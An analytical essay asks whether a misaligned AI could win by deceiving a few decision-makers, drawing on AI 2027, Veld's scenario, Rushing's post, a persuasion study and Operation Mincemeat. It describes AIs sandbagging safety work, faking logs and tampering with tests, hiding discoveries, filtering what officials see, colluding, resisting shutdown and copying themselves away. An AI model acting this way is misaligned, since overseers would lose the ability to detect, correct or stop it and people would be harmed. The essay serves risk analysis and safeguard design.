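# Could a misaligned AI succeed by deceiving only a few key decision-makers?

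## The argument that misleading a few people is enough

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers can retrain it or switch it off, as long as they know what it is doing and still have the means to act. The AI would therefore be more likely to achieve its goals if it hid them, or misled people about events, until nobody could interfere. Whether this could work depends a good deal on how many people it would have to mislead.

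The usual objection is that humanity would notice a takeover and resist it, because the world has a multipolar information environment, where many independent media, states, firms and AI systems produce and check information. A takeover of any size would leave traces, such as payments, computing jobs that nobody ordered and officials who suddenly lose their posts. A journalist, a rival company, a victim or another AI would find some of these and have a reason to publish them. Evidence from someone the deceiver does not control is called outside exposure. To prevent it, the AI would need an information monopoly, meaning control over what everyone, or everyone who matters, can learn. No government has one over the whole world, and an AI with competitors would struggle to get one.

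According to this argument, a misaligned AI could succeed even if much of the public found out, perhaps early on. It would have to mislead only the key decision-makers whose consent or inaction its plan needs, such as a head of government, a laboratory's leaders or the operators of a system.

1. Only a few people can stop the AI.
2. Those people rely on a small number of channels for what they know.
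3. The AI can shape what comes through those channels.
4. Exposure elsewhere fails to reach those people, or fails to persuade them, before the decision window closes.

The decision window is the time between the start of a deception and the point after which correcting it no longer changes the outcome. If all four premises hold, the AI succeeds even though many people outside the deceived group know the truth. A critic needs to refute only one premise, and different critics dispute different ones.

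Some deny premise 1, that only a few people can stop the AI. Courts, legislatures, armed forces, cloud companies and foreign governments can each cut off money, electricity or computers without the permission of a misled laboratory director. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives a different reason to doubt the premise. He expects AI systems to run factories, data centres, investment firms and much of law enforcement before anything goes badly wrong. By then, very few humans will understand the domains that matter most. He allows that a single AI might outmanoeuvre a world still run by humans, but he thinks this scenario is more likely, and in it the people at the top may be unable to stop anything even if they are not deceived.

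Premise 2, the small number of channels, depends on how many channels are independent. A head of government hears from ministers, civil servants, intelligence services, newspapers, lobbyists and family, and anyone with power has a strong motive to ask around about who might take it away. But reports that look independent can have a common source. In Operation Fortitude in 1944, double agents (spies who appeared to serve Germany while working under British control) sent separate reports supporting one false order of battle, an estimate of which military units an enemy has, how strong they are and where they stand. Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and he argues that many of them may fail at the same time. If he is right, an official's twelve AI monitors could amount to something closer to one independent channel.

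Doubts about premise 3, that the AI can shape the channels, usually concern politicians. Developers will filter what their systems say on sensitive questions, and an AI adviser is only one of many sources a politician hears from. The premise is easier to defend when the people being deceived are the system's operators, because they judge the system largely by test results and logs, which it may be able to alter. Christiano describes a range of such cases. In the mildest, an AI writes code that interferes with the tests meant to check it. In a more serious case it writes elaborate false logs, and in the most serious it compromises a server so that a person who logs in to investigate finds nothing wrong.

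People who trust competing media and competing AIs deny premise 4. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong forum discussion, contains a version of their argument: seeking power over others means competing against everyone else on earth, so if AI makes people more equally persuasive, many more will compete. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* makes the opposing point with the example of climate change, where an extensive scientific consensus about dire consequences has not produced enough coordinated action. But cost and politics slow climate policy as much as disbelief does, so the comparison supports only the claim that decision-makers can know a fact and still not act on it.

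### An adviser who is usually right

Cody Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues in detail that officials will let an AI shape what they believe. Rushing has run tabletop exercises on AI 2027, a published scenario of very fast AI progress in which an AI wins over an oversight committee, and he thinks most participants underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be. His argument concerns AIs that outperform humans at every task a person can do remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. He assumes these AIs are trying hard to make officials believe certain falsehoods, either because a foreign state has tampered with their training or because they seek power in general. He also assumes that training does not reliably fix the models' goals, that different models may collude, and that nobody has put safeguards in place.

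His central example is a busy politician whose AI tries to convince him that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The AI tells him so in its ordinary helpful tone. Over the following month, other evidence seems to confirm this. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report with compelling graphs that make the adviser's foreign policy advice look consistently bad. Angry emails from constituents, some real and some fake, arrive about an issue the adviser had told the politician to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments available. He also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

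The AI in this story does most of its persuading before it lies. It earns the politician's trust with true and useful advice, and can then rely on that trust to support any later claim. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, had already raised the possibility that people who treat these systems as assistants or colleagues will come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them. Rushing adds that deference would be reasonable given the evidence the politician has. An honest adviser and a deceptive one that lied very rarely would both have been right about the infrastructure bill, so the AI's record gives him strong evidence that it is competent but almost no evidence of whether it is honest.

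Rushing lists eight things that shape what people believe: a source's past usefulness, the beliefs of the people around them, the views of authorities, repeated exposure, personal gain, fit with their identity, evidence, and a general habit of seeking the truth. He thinks a powerful AI could exploit nearly all of them, though he has some doubt about personal gain. The habit of seeking the truth is the hardest to exploit, but he expects most officials not to have it. He also suspects, though he gives little argument for it, that the AI would seldom need to lie outright, since it could highlight some true evidence and leave out the rest. He thinks the AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting an old colleague, but could not persuade them that 1+1=3.

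One objection is that governments adopt technology slowly, so the AI would never reach the people it has to mislead. Rushing cites developments from before the end of January 2026 in response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon network, with leading models to follow "very soon" on every classified and unclassified network in the department. Legislative staff were using AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. The US government had launched a Tech Force of about 1,000 specialists to speed up adoption. This is good evidence that AI can reach decision-makers but rather weak evidence that they will defer to it, since a general can chat with a model every day and still ignore its advice.

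A commenter on Rushing's post gave two more relevant cases from Britain. Police banned an Israeli football club's fans from a match, citing an earlier visit to Britain that an AI had made up. An employment ruling reportedly contained case law that an AI had invented. In both cases, professionals included false AI output in official decisions, and the errors were corrected afterwards. Neither case was a deception, because nobody planned the errors.

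One objection is that people are stubborn, especially about beliefs that go against their interests. Rushing replies that it is mostly distrustful people who will lose out, because an official who checks everything moves more slowly than a rival who doesn't, and loses to him. This is plausible for routine work but less so for his own example, because the politician is also worse off if he wrongly loses a good adviser, and people in politics have plenty of practice at asking who gains from an accusation. Rushing describes the incentives to trust well, but he has no evidence on how officials weigh them against the incentives to check.

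The last objection Rushing considers is that the people harmed by a lie, or other AIs, will catch it and speak up. His first answer is that the AI decides what the politician sees, so it can leave out a correction or summarise it uncharitably. Even if a correction gets through, perhaps because someone about to lose his job demands a hearing in person, Rushing expects the politician to count it as one argument against many and carry on. He cites the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The example fits poorly, since those executives profited from the claim and may not have believed what they said in public.

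He takes rival AIs more seriously and calls them a possible reason for hope. A second AI that the politician trusts equally could expose the first, but it would need a motive and a position from which it could see the lie. Even then, he is unsure how the politician would respond. The politician might set up a procedure for settling such disputes, come to distrust all AIs, or side with one of them. The politician might correctly conclude that the first AI was lying, or dismiss the lie as the sort of mistake these systems sometimes make.

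Several of Rushing's proposed safeguards are ways to break up common sources. Governments could position AIs with conflicting goals to check each other, and avoid large shared memories that copies of one model might use to coordinate. Outside researchers could test models for truthfulness and publicise any lies they find. Developers could train a model to stop repeating a falsehood once someone in government has noticed it. He thinks these safeguards would help somewhat but not fully solve the problem.

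### The comparison with human advisers

The best reply in the comments under Rushing's post is that governments already deal with mildly misaligned advisers. Human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats their own field studies or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This is a real problem, but it has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expects, with low confidence, that AI advisers will cause about as much trouble, unless the situation becomes so strange that leaders cannot follow it even with the help of advisers who argue against each other, and the simple default choices lead to catastrophe. He adds that developers will probably not let AIs say whatever they like on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. He also asks what catastrophic idea an AI would convince people of that human advisers would not have already.

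Rushing answers that the AI he describes can influence more people than a human adviser can, and does more of their thinking for them. A human adviser who wants to mislead one minister has trouble influencing all the others too. The minister also still does nearly all the important thinking about whether the advice is true, what the adviser's motives are and what the people who disagree have to say. Rushing's AI is both adviser and executive assistant. It summarises the documents and the conversations, including those in which somebody objects, so he doubts that it even needs to be very persuasive.

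His response to the request for a concrete catastrophe is less convincing. He says he has no particular guess, and suggests that many decisions could be harmless individually but disastrous together, or that a small set of very important ones might be enough. Premise 1 therefore has little support, because he cannot say how few people make the decisions without identifying them.

Rushing and the commenter end up closer than they began. The commenter grants that with AIs as capable as the ones Rushing means, leaders would feel a strong temptation to defer on every question of strategy. He objects to calling this persuasion, since on Rushing's account it matters very little how persuasive the AI is. The objection seems right, and it means that tests of how well a model argues would reveal less about the danger than a record of how often officials overrule their AI and how often they check its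 summaries against the originals. The two still disagree about how capable AIs will be while humans can still act.

### One person or a mass

The argument also assumes that misleading a few people is easier than misleading the public, but people who study persuasion disagree about whether it is.

Someone trying to persuade a large group can succeed even if most of the group is unconvinced. Good salespeople succeed largely by finding the right audience and making many attempts, and confidence tricksters rely on the minority who are susceptible. An AI that needs one particular minister cannot switch to a more gullible one. Knowing the target also gives the AI only a limited advantage. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that AI will change political campaigns by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, not merely through psychological profiles. Elsewhere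 Olejnik writes that personalised messages have shown limited effects in practice.

However, it is hard to keep a large audience in conversation. The Butler Eagle, a regional American newspaper, describes research in which a ten-minute conversation with an AI persuaded people while a 200-word text did little, and notes that campaigns may struggle to get voters to talk to a bot at length. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects no significant effect on election results in the near future. An official who uses an AI assistant all day already spends that much time talking to it. The AI can also tell each official something different in private, whereas a public message gives everyone the same words, including the people most likely to spot its flaws.

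Olejnik's point about personalisation weakens one part of Rushing's case, that the AI can use its knowledge of the politician to frame each claim. It doesn't affect the larger part, which depends on trust and on control of what the politician reads. The advantage of a small target comes from this kind of access, so a few decision-makers are probably easier to mislead when they already depend on the AI than when it has to approach them from outside like any other lobbyist. The argument that rival persuaders will compete with the AI is also weaker here, because anybody can post to the public but few people or programs can put something in front of a minister.

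### Decision window and exposure delay

Premise 4 is about time, and the original objection leaves time out. Exposure delay is the time that exposure takes to be found, to reach the decision-makers, to be believed and to be acted on. Both clocks start when the deception starts, so the test is simple:

*time to find + time to reach + time to believe + time to act < decision window*

Exposure helps only if the delay is shorter than the window. If the decision-makers never believe the evidence, the delay never ends, so exposure doesn't help however long the window is.

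A multipolar information environment mainly shortens the time it takes to discover a fraud, because thousands of journalists and rival firms will find it faster than a single inspector would. It does less to shorten the time it takes a busy leader to hear of the fraud, and it may not shorten the time it takes him to believe it, particularly if he already regards the accusers as enemies. Secrecy adds further delay when the people who could refute a claim do not know that anyone has made it.

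How long a deception must last depends on the decision. Operation Mincemeat, the 1943 British deception that used forged letters, had to hold only until the Allies were ashore in Sicily. A politician deceived into dismissing a good adviser can in principle rehire him a year later, so exposing the deception may help long after the dismissal, unless the adviser was the only person who would have blocked something irreversible in the meantime. A deceiver that can choose its moment will prefer decisions that require the deception to last only a short time.

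Rushing thinks the AI has an advantage because it needs to succeed only occasionally, while humans have to be vigilant all the time. This holds if one success is enough. But if the AI needs many small deceptions, as he suggests in the comments, each one is another chance for exposure. To use invented numbers, if each of twenty lies had an independent 5% risk of being exposed in time, the chance that all of them would survive is only 36%. When Rushing imagined two AIs arguing in front of a politician, he left open whether one exposure would destroy the AI's credibility or the official would dismiss it as a glitch.

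### A committee of ten

When key decision-makers act as a group, it matters a great deal whether they have separate sources. In an illustrative case, with figures chosen for convenience, a false report reaches a committee of ten and has a 60% chance of fooling each member. If the members judge independently, the report has a 63% chance of fooling a majority of at least six, but only a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of fooling all ten. If the members instead rely on one common source, so that either all of them are fooled or none are, the chance of fooling all ten is 60%.

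Here, a common source slightly lowers the deceiver's chance of winning a majority vote, but makes it a hundred times more likely that every member is deceived. That matters even if the committee decides by majority, because a single member who sees through the report can argue with the others, ask for a delay or call a journalist. At least one member sees through it 99.4% of the time when members judge independently, but only 40% of the time when they rely on a common source.

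A common source affects the chance of fooling a majority differently when the report is less convincing. A report that fools each member with probability 0.3 wins over a majority of independent members less than 5% of the time, but it wins over a committee that relies on one common source 30% of the time. A mediocre deceiver thus gains far more from controlling the common source than a brilliant one does. Real committees fall between these extremes, since members share a briefing but also read different newspapers and talk to different friends. Even partial dependence raises the risk of fooling everyone. In the original example, if the ten members judge as a block half the time and separately otherwise, the report fools all ten about 30% of the time.

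## A scenario in which an AI wins over an oversight committee

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, is a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might develop over the next few years. Its authors wrote it to make their forecast concrete enough for others to dispute. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and presented the result as one of many possible futures. At the time of publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach general human-level ability, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Because the story specifies who knows what, and when, readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcome, though it can't show how a real committee would vote.

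### The leak and the vote

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field of AI. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Training rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at hard tasks, and rewarded honesty only where the trainers could check it. Agent-4 now wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

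When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing them badly. Tools that give a rough reading of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. These tools often raise false alarms, and each result could be one of the quirks that AI systems regularly show, but together the results worry the researchers enough to write a memo. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to the older Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

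In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments learn that the Americans have been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and demand a pause at summits that India, Israel, Russia and China join. The White House, already nervous about the speed of AI progress and the power of OpenBrain, sets up an Oversight Committee that includes both government employees and the company's leaders.

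The worried researchers brief the committee and ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last moment. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings that branch here. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

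Up to the vote, exposure went about as well as it could have. Insiders found the problem within weeks, the press made it public, and the committee heard the case from the people who knew it best. But the committee wasn't convinced, though some members may have accepted that the danger was real. A member who saw, say, a 30% chance that Agent-4 was hostile could still vote to keep it if he thought losing to China was more likely and nearly as bad.

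The majority is right that the evidence is inconclusive, but it misjudges the value of the lead. A two-month lead over DeepCent helps the United States only if OpenBrain controls the leading AI, and the memo gives reasons to doubt that it does. The race with China therefore can't settle the committee's question, though six members seem to have decided on that basis.

Agent-4 has hidden its aims well enough to keep the evidence ambiguous, but at this stage humans with their own motives do most of the persuading. This makes the story more plausible in one respect, since Agent-4 doesn't need superhuman persuasive skill. It also makes the vote look less like a triumph of AI deception and more like an ordinary conflict of interest, because the company's leaders help decide whether the company may keep using its best product. A committee without those leaders might have voted differently on the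 same evidence.

### After the vote

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. By November Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which has read the company's messages and email and understands its internal politics better than any group of humans. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that the members never see any. It also knows what would make them trust it more, and supplies plenty of that. AI 2027 remarks that persuading them isn't particularly difficult, because they have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. The members are jubilant and give Agent-5 more autonomy.

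The people who could contradict the AI are still there. The safety team keeps writing memos, but the company ignores them, as it has ignored many others. In Beijing, safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary so badly that he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

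By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do for hours every day. Those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it, much as Rushing expects distrustful officials to. A few outsiders warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence, such as its habit of playing down arguments against its own interests. People also remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. The scenario describes this December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The decision window therefore stays open for about three months after the memo. Exposure comes near the start, and the committee never changes its mind.

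Early in 2028, DeepCent's newest AI is better placed to expose Agent-5 than any journalist. It is mildly superhuman and suspicious of its American rival, and it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, so the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each then tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying new weapons. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor. It is meant to serve both nations but actually serves the two AIs, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

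DeepCent's AI would gain little from exposing Agent-5, because humans who learned how Agent-5 had deceived them would probably look harder at DeepCent's AI as well. This weakens the usual reason for expecting competing AIs to expose each other, which is that a rival gains from exposure. It is much less certain that two misaligned AIs could strike such a bargain and trust each other to keep it. AI 2027 supposes that superintelligent systems would have ways to make binding agreements, a large assumption that nobody can check yet.

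### The same committee votes the other way

In the second ending the committee again splits 6–4, but this time for slowing down. Only two of the ten members need to change sides. In the scenario, they do so because of immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, so the leak may well decide the outcome here, though it achieved little in the first ending.

The new majority neither concludes that Agent-4 is hostile nor shuts it down at once. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies had used to communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which gives it five times as much relevant expertise and reduces groupthink. The researchers then isolate several earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions. All claim that their research is too complicated for humans to understand,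 but they contradict each other on follow-up questions. Agent-4 turns out to have been hiding discoveries so that it could use them to control its successor. This evidence convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down, though according to a note, most people would have been satisfied with far less.

Members need much less convincing to vote for a slowdown than to shut the AI down for good. They only have to think the suspicion is worth checking, and circumstantial evidence is enough for that. The delay gives researchers time to find better evidence, but OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. The authors say they prefer the vote to slow down but don't recommend this ending as a plan. In July 2026 they published their own proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) until 2040.

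One reader asked why Agent-4 doesn't talk its way out in this ending, since it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could presumably see the discussions about its own fate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that he had considered this objection earlier and left the story as it was. He suggested that Agent-4 might excel at AI research but not be good enough at corporate politics to get the outcome it wants. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could respond. Trying to escape while people were still collecting evidence would have been very risky. Kokotajlo added that the race ending already describes what happens if Agent-4 can persuade the committee, so the objection may just be a reason to think the slowdown ending is less likely.

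The reader wasn't satisfied. He doubted that OpenBrain could plan and test the memory lock without its own head of security noticing. He also pointed out that Agent-4 had quieter options, such as giving more help to the faction that wanted speed, or revealing wrongdoing by committee members who wanted caution. Kokotajlo answered that players had not tried such things in his group's wargames, perhaps because they lacked imagination. He called the reader's objection the best he had received so far.

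His point about uneven abilities is the strongest of these replies, but it makes the hopeful ending depend on timing. In the race ending, Agent-5 outmaneuvers every human in the company about a month after the vote. If both endings describe the same world, the committee can safely deliberate about an AI only during the short period when it is dangerous enough to worry them but still bad at politics. A harsher review, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), describes the race ending as the only realistic path presented and the other as containing "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

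### Several companies instead of one

The reviewer in *Thoughts on AI 2027* also objects to the lone front-runner, because he thinks OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others are too close together for one company to stand in for all of them. Steven Veld explores a closer race in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario he wrote with help from Kokotajlo's team. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 a month behind. Veld's other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that one flaw of the slowdown ending was that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

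In Veld's story, competition brings powerful AIs to market sooner. In the early summer of 2027, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital network's software, and four patients die. Congress then requires the companies to give their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing. By the time the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the public has already seen an AI kill people, and the government has a place to send a suspect AI for testing.

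Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction. The executive branch asks for more evidence, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the AI of the newly merged Elaris and NeuroMorph, to test each other. The Department of Energy runs copies of both, isolated from the companies' other copies so that they can't collude. For a week they examine each other's memories, set each other tasks and look for signs of deception, using hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3, which is honest, becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 is more capable and willing to cheat, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's record. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

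The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. According to the official report, more training would probably not fix either AI if it was hostile. The White House decides that it can't run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned". Elara-3 stays in use under strict controls.

The evidence here is still inconclusive, though stronger than in *AI 2027* because it includes a test as well as a memo. The larger difference is that the committee in the race ending kept the AI because nobody could prove it was dangerous, whereas Veld's President asks only whether it probably is. He is also freer to act, because Elara-3 can take over much of Agent-4's work and Washington still believes it is ahead of China. He makes the decision himself, without a vote by OpenBrain executives.

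Veld acknowledges that some of this follows from his other assumptions. He makes alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, and he explains that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the better outcome. He is unsure whether having more AIs helps, since a wider variety makes both an honest one and a hostile one more likely. One commenter thinks he expects too much of the government and the public, and predicts that the evidence against Agent-4 would be the day's headline before everyone went back to arguing about something else.

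The test of one AI by another depends above all on Elara-3's honesty. Two hostile AIs could have vouched for each other, and the scientists would have had trouble noticing. Keeping the AIs apart helps, but in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the isolated versions of Agent-4 all came up with the same simple excuse without communicating. This would presumably be harder for two models from different companies than for versions of a single model. Veld adds that an honest AI has an advantage because its account, unlike a false one, has no holes. That advantage grows with the time available for questions, and the Department of Energy allowed a week.

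Things go worse in China. DeepCent has obtained a copy of Agent-4, and the company's own AI, Deep-1, has secretly become Agent-4's partner. Chinese researchers use Deep-1 to help interpret the published American test results, and it subtly steers them towards doubting those results. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3, and that the Americans shut it down because it would not support their ambitions. This suits leaders who already believed that the United States wanted to dominate the world.

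These researchers can read the exposure in a rival government's public report. Deep-1 doesn't need to hide the report, because it controls how they understand it. Rushing predicts that an AI assistant will do the same to a politician by summarising corrections uncharitably. Deep-1's deception only partly works, though. DeepCent still worries about sabotage, and its own AI is now nearly as good as Agent-4, so it freezes its copies of Agent-4. As in Washington, uncertain people find it easier to give up a dangerous system when they have a replacement. But the replacement is Deep-1 under a new name, and the researchers haven't thought to doubt it.

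The President's order doesn't finish Agent-4 either, which has copied itself to computers elsewhere. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that they have good reason not to trust it completely, but that they should trust the United States even less. More than a dozen governments refuse the American terms and start using Agent-4. They know about the accusation, but discount it because the accusation comes from a competitor. The crisis ends in a deal that gives Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor three-quarters of outer space. Elara-3 agrees to these terms, although it reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which approves.

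An American president can shut down the copies in America, but once other governments can run the AI, each of them can keep it going. This adds to the number of key decision-makers, but it helps the AI, which now needs to win over only the most willing of them to survive.

### Whether an AI could persuade such people

Both scenarios assume that a capable AI could sway senior officials or their experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the related claim that AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.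 A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

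| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AIs, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead over the debaters, estimated separately for each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

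In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. For both humans and AIs, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, an earlier study led by Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025, similarly found that supplying information was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes.

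Adapting the message to the listener may matter less. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, careful listening or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts. The persuaders described their own methods, so this is only indirect evidence about an AI that has studied a minister for months.

In the study, false claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. A committee member who relied on his own sense of whether an AI was honest would probably do no better, so any protection would have to come from someone who checks the claims.

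The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got a new bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on what they gave. This fading would be reassuring if a deceiver had to keep people convinced for a year after one conversation, but it matters less for a committee that votes the same week or officials who talk to the AI every day. The researchers leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

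These results are strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled strangers in text, but much weaker evidence about how the Oversight Committee would respond. The participants were paid volunteers from an online survey pool who could lose at most £1. They had no staff to check claims, heard only one side in each conversation and answered within minutes. Officials deciding whether to shut down their country's best AI would have advisers on both sides, weeks to think and a good deal to lose. They would also know that they were dealing with an AI, although earlier research cited in the paper found that labelling messages as AI-written doesn't make them less persuasive. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about a topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less), so expertise alone may not protect a committee very well.

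The experiments also apply differently to the two stages of *AI 2027*. Humans argued Agent-4's case before the October vote, so the story up to that point doesn't require a persuasive AI. In November, Agent-5 benefits from trust it has already earned and from control over what the committee sees, neither of which was part of the experiments. The experiments do suggest that a committee could remove much of an AI's advantage in debate by holding it to the same length and pace as the humans who disagree with it, but this wouldn't help with evidence the AI had already kept from the committee.

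## Operation Mincemeat, 1943: forged letters meant for the German high command

In January 1943, with victory in North Africa in sight, American and British leaders met at Casablanca to decide where to attack next. According to the U.S. Army, they considered Greece, the Balkans, Crete and Sardinia before choosing Sicily. The island was an obvious target. Bennett explains in *What was Operation Mincemeat?* that it would give the Allies a secure shipping route through the Mediterranean and good airfields for attacking mainland Italy.

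On 8 February Foreign Armies West, the section that assessed the western Allies for the German high command, also concluded that Sicily was the likely first target of a campaign against Italy. It warned that the Allies were hard to spy on and were increasingly using deception, so espionage alone would not reveal their plans. The Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Sicilian Campaign* (1947), a Canadian study of captured German papers, translates the assessment.

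The British therefore had to persuade the Germans to abandon a correct belief, but they only had to convince a few people. Hitler and the high command's operations staff decided where German divisions went, and they relied on Foreign Armies West to interpret the evidence.

Two British officers, Charles Cholmondeley and Ewen Montagu, modelled their plan on a real accident. In September 1942 an RAF flying boat had crashed off Cádiz, killing a courier who carried details of the coming invasion of North Africa. Spain returned the bodies, but according to The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler*, the British had to assume the Germans might have seen the courier's papers. Spain was formally neutral, but many of its officials favoured Germany.

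Cholmondeley and Montagu obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died after eating rat poison. They dressed him as "Major William Martin" of the Royal Marines, filled his pockets with love letters, ticket stubs and unpaid bills, and attached a briefcase to him. Early on 30 April 1943 a submarine released the body off Huelva, in southern Spain, where a German intelligence officer had good contacts.

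Two of the letters in the briefcase mattered most. In one, General Archibald Nye, a senior officer in London, told General Harold Alexander in North Africa about reinforcements for landings at two places in Greece. Nye wrote it himself so that it would sound natural. In the other, Lord Mountbatten introduced Martin to the naval commander in the Mediterranean as an expert on landings. It included a joke about sardines, which Montagu hoped the Germans would take as a hint at Sardinia.

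Nye's letter also named Sicily as a place the Allies would only pretend to attack. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* (2022) reports that Montagu reasoned the Germans could then dismiss any true intelligence about Sicily as part of the pretence. The letter even used Husky, the real codeword for the Sicily landing, as the codeword for Greece. Contrary evidence normally weakens a lie, but anyone who believed these letters already had an explanation for it.

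### From the beach to Hitler

A careful post-mortem could have ended the operation, since Michael had been dead for about three months. Zabecki (2023) recounts in *Operation Mincemeat* that Bernard Spilsbury, a leading pathologist, had assured Montagu that nobody in Spain had the experience to detect the trick. When the doctors in Huelva examined the body on 1 May, the British vice-consul suggested that they finish early because of the heat and the smell. They agreed and certified that Martin had drowned.

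The Spanish Navy kept the briefcase, and for nine days the Germans could not get at the letters. Meanwhile London used a code it knew the Germans had broken to send the vice-consul urgent messages, telling him to recover the case before anyone read its secret contents. To the Germans, the messages would have looked like separate evidence that the letters were valuable, but both came from the same source.

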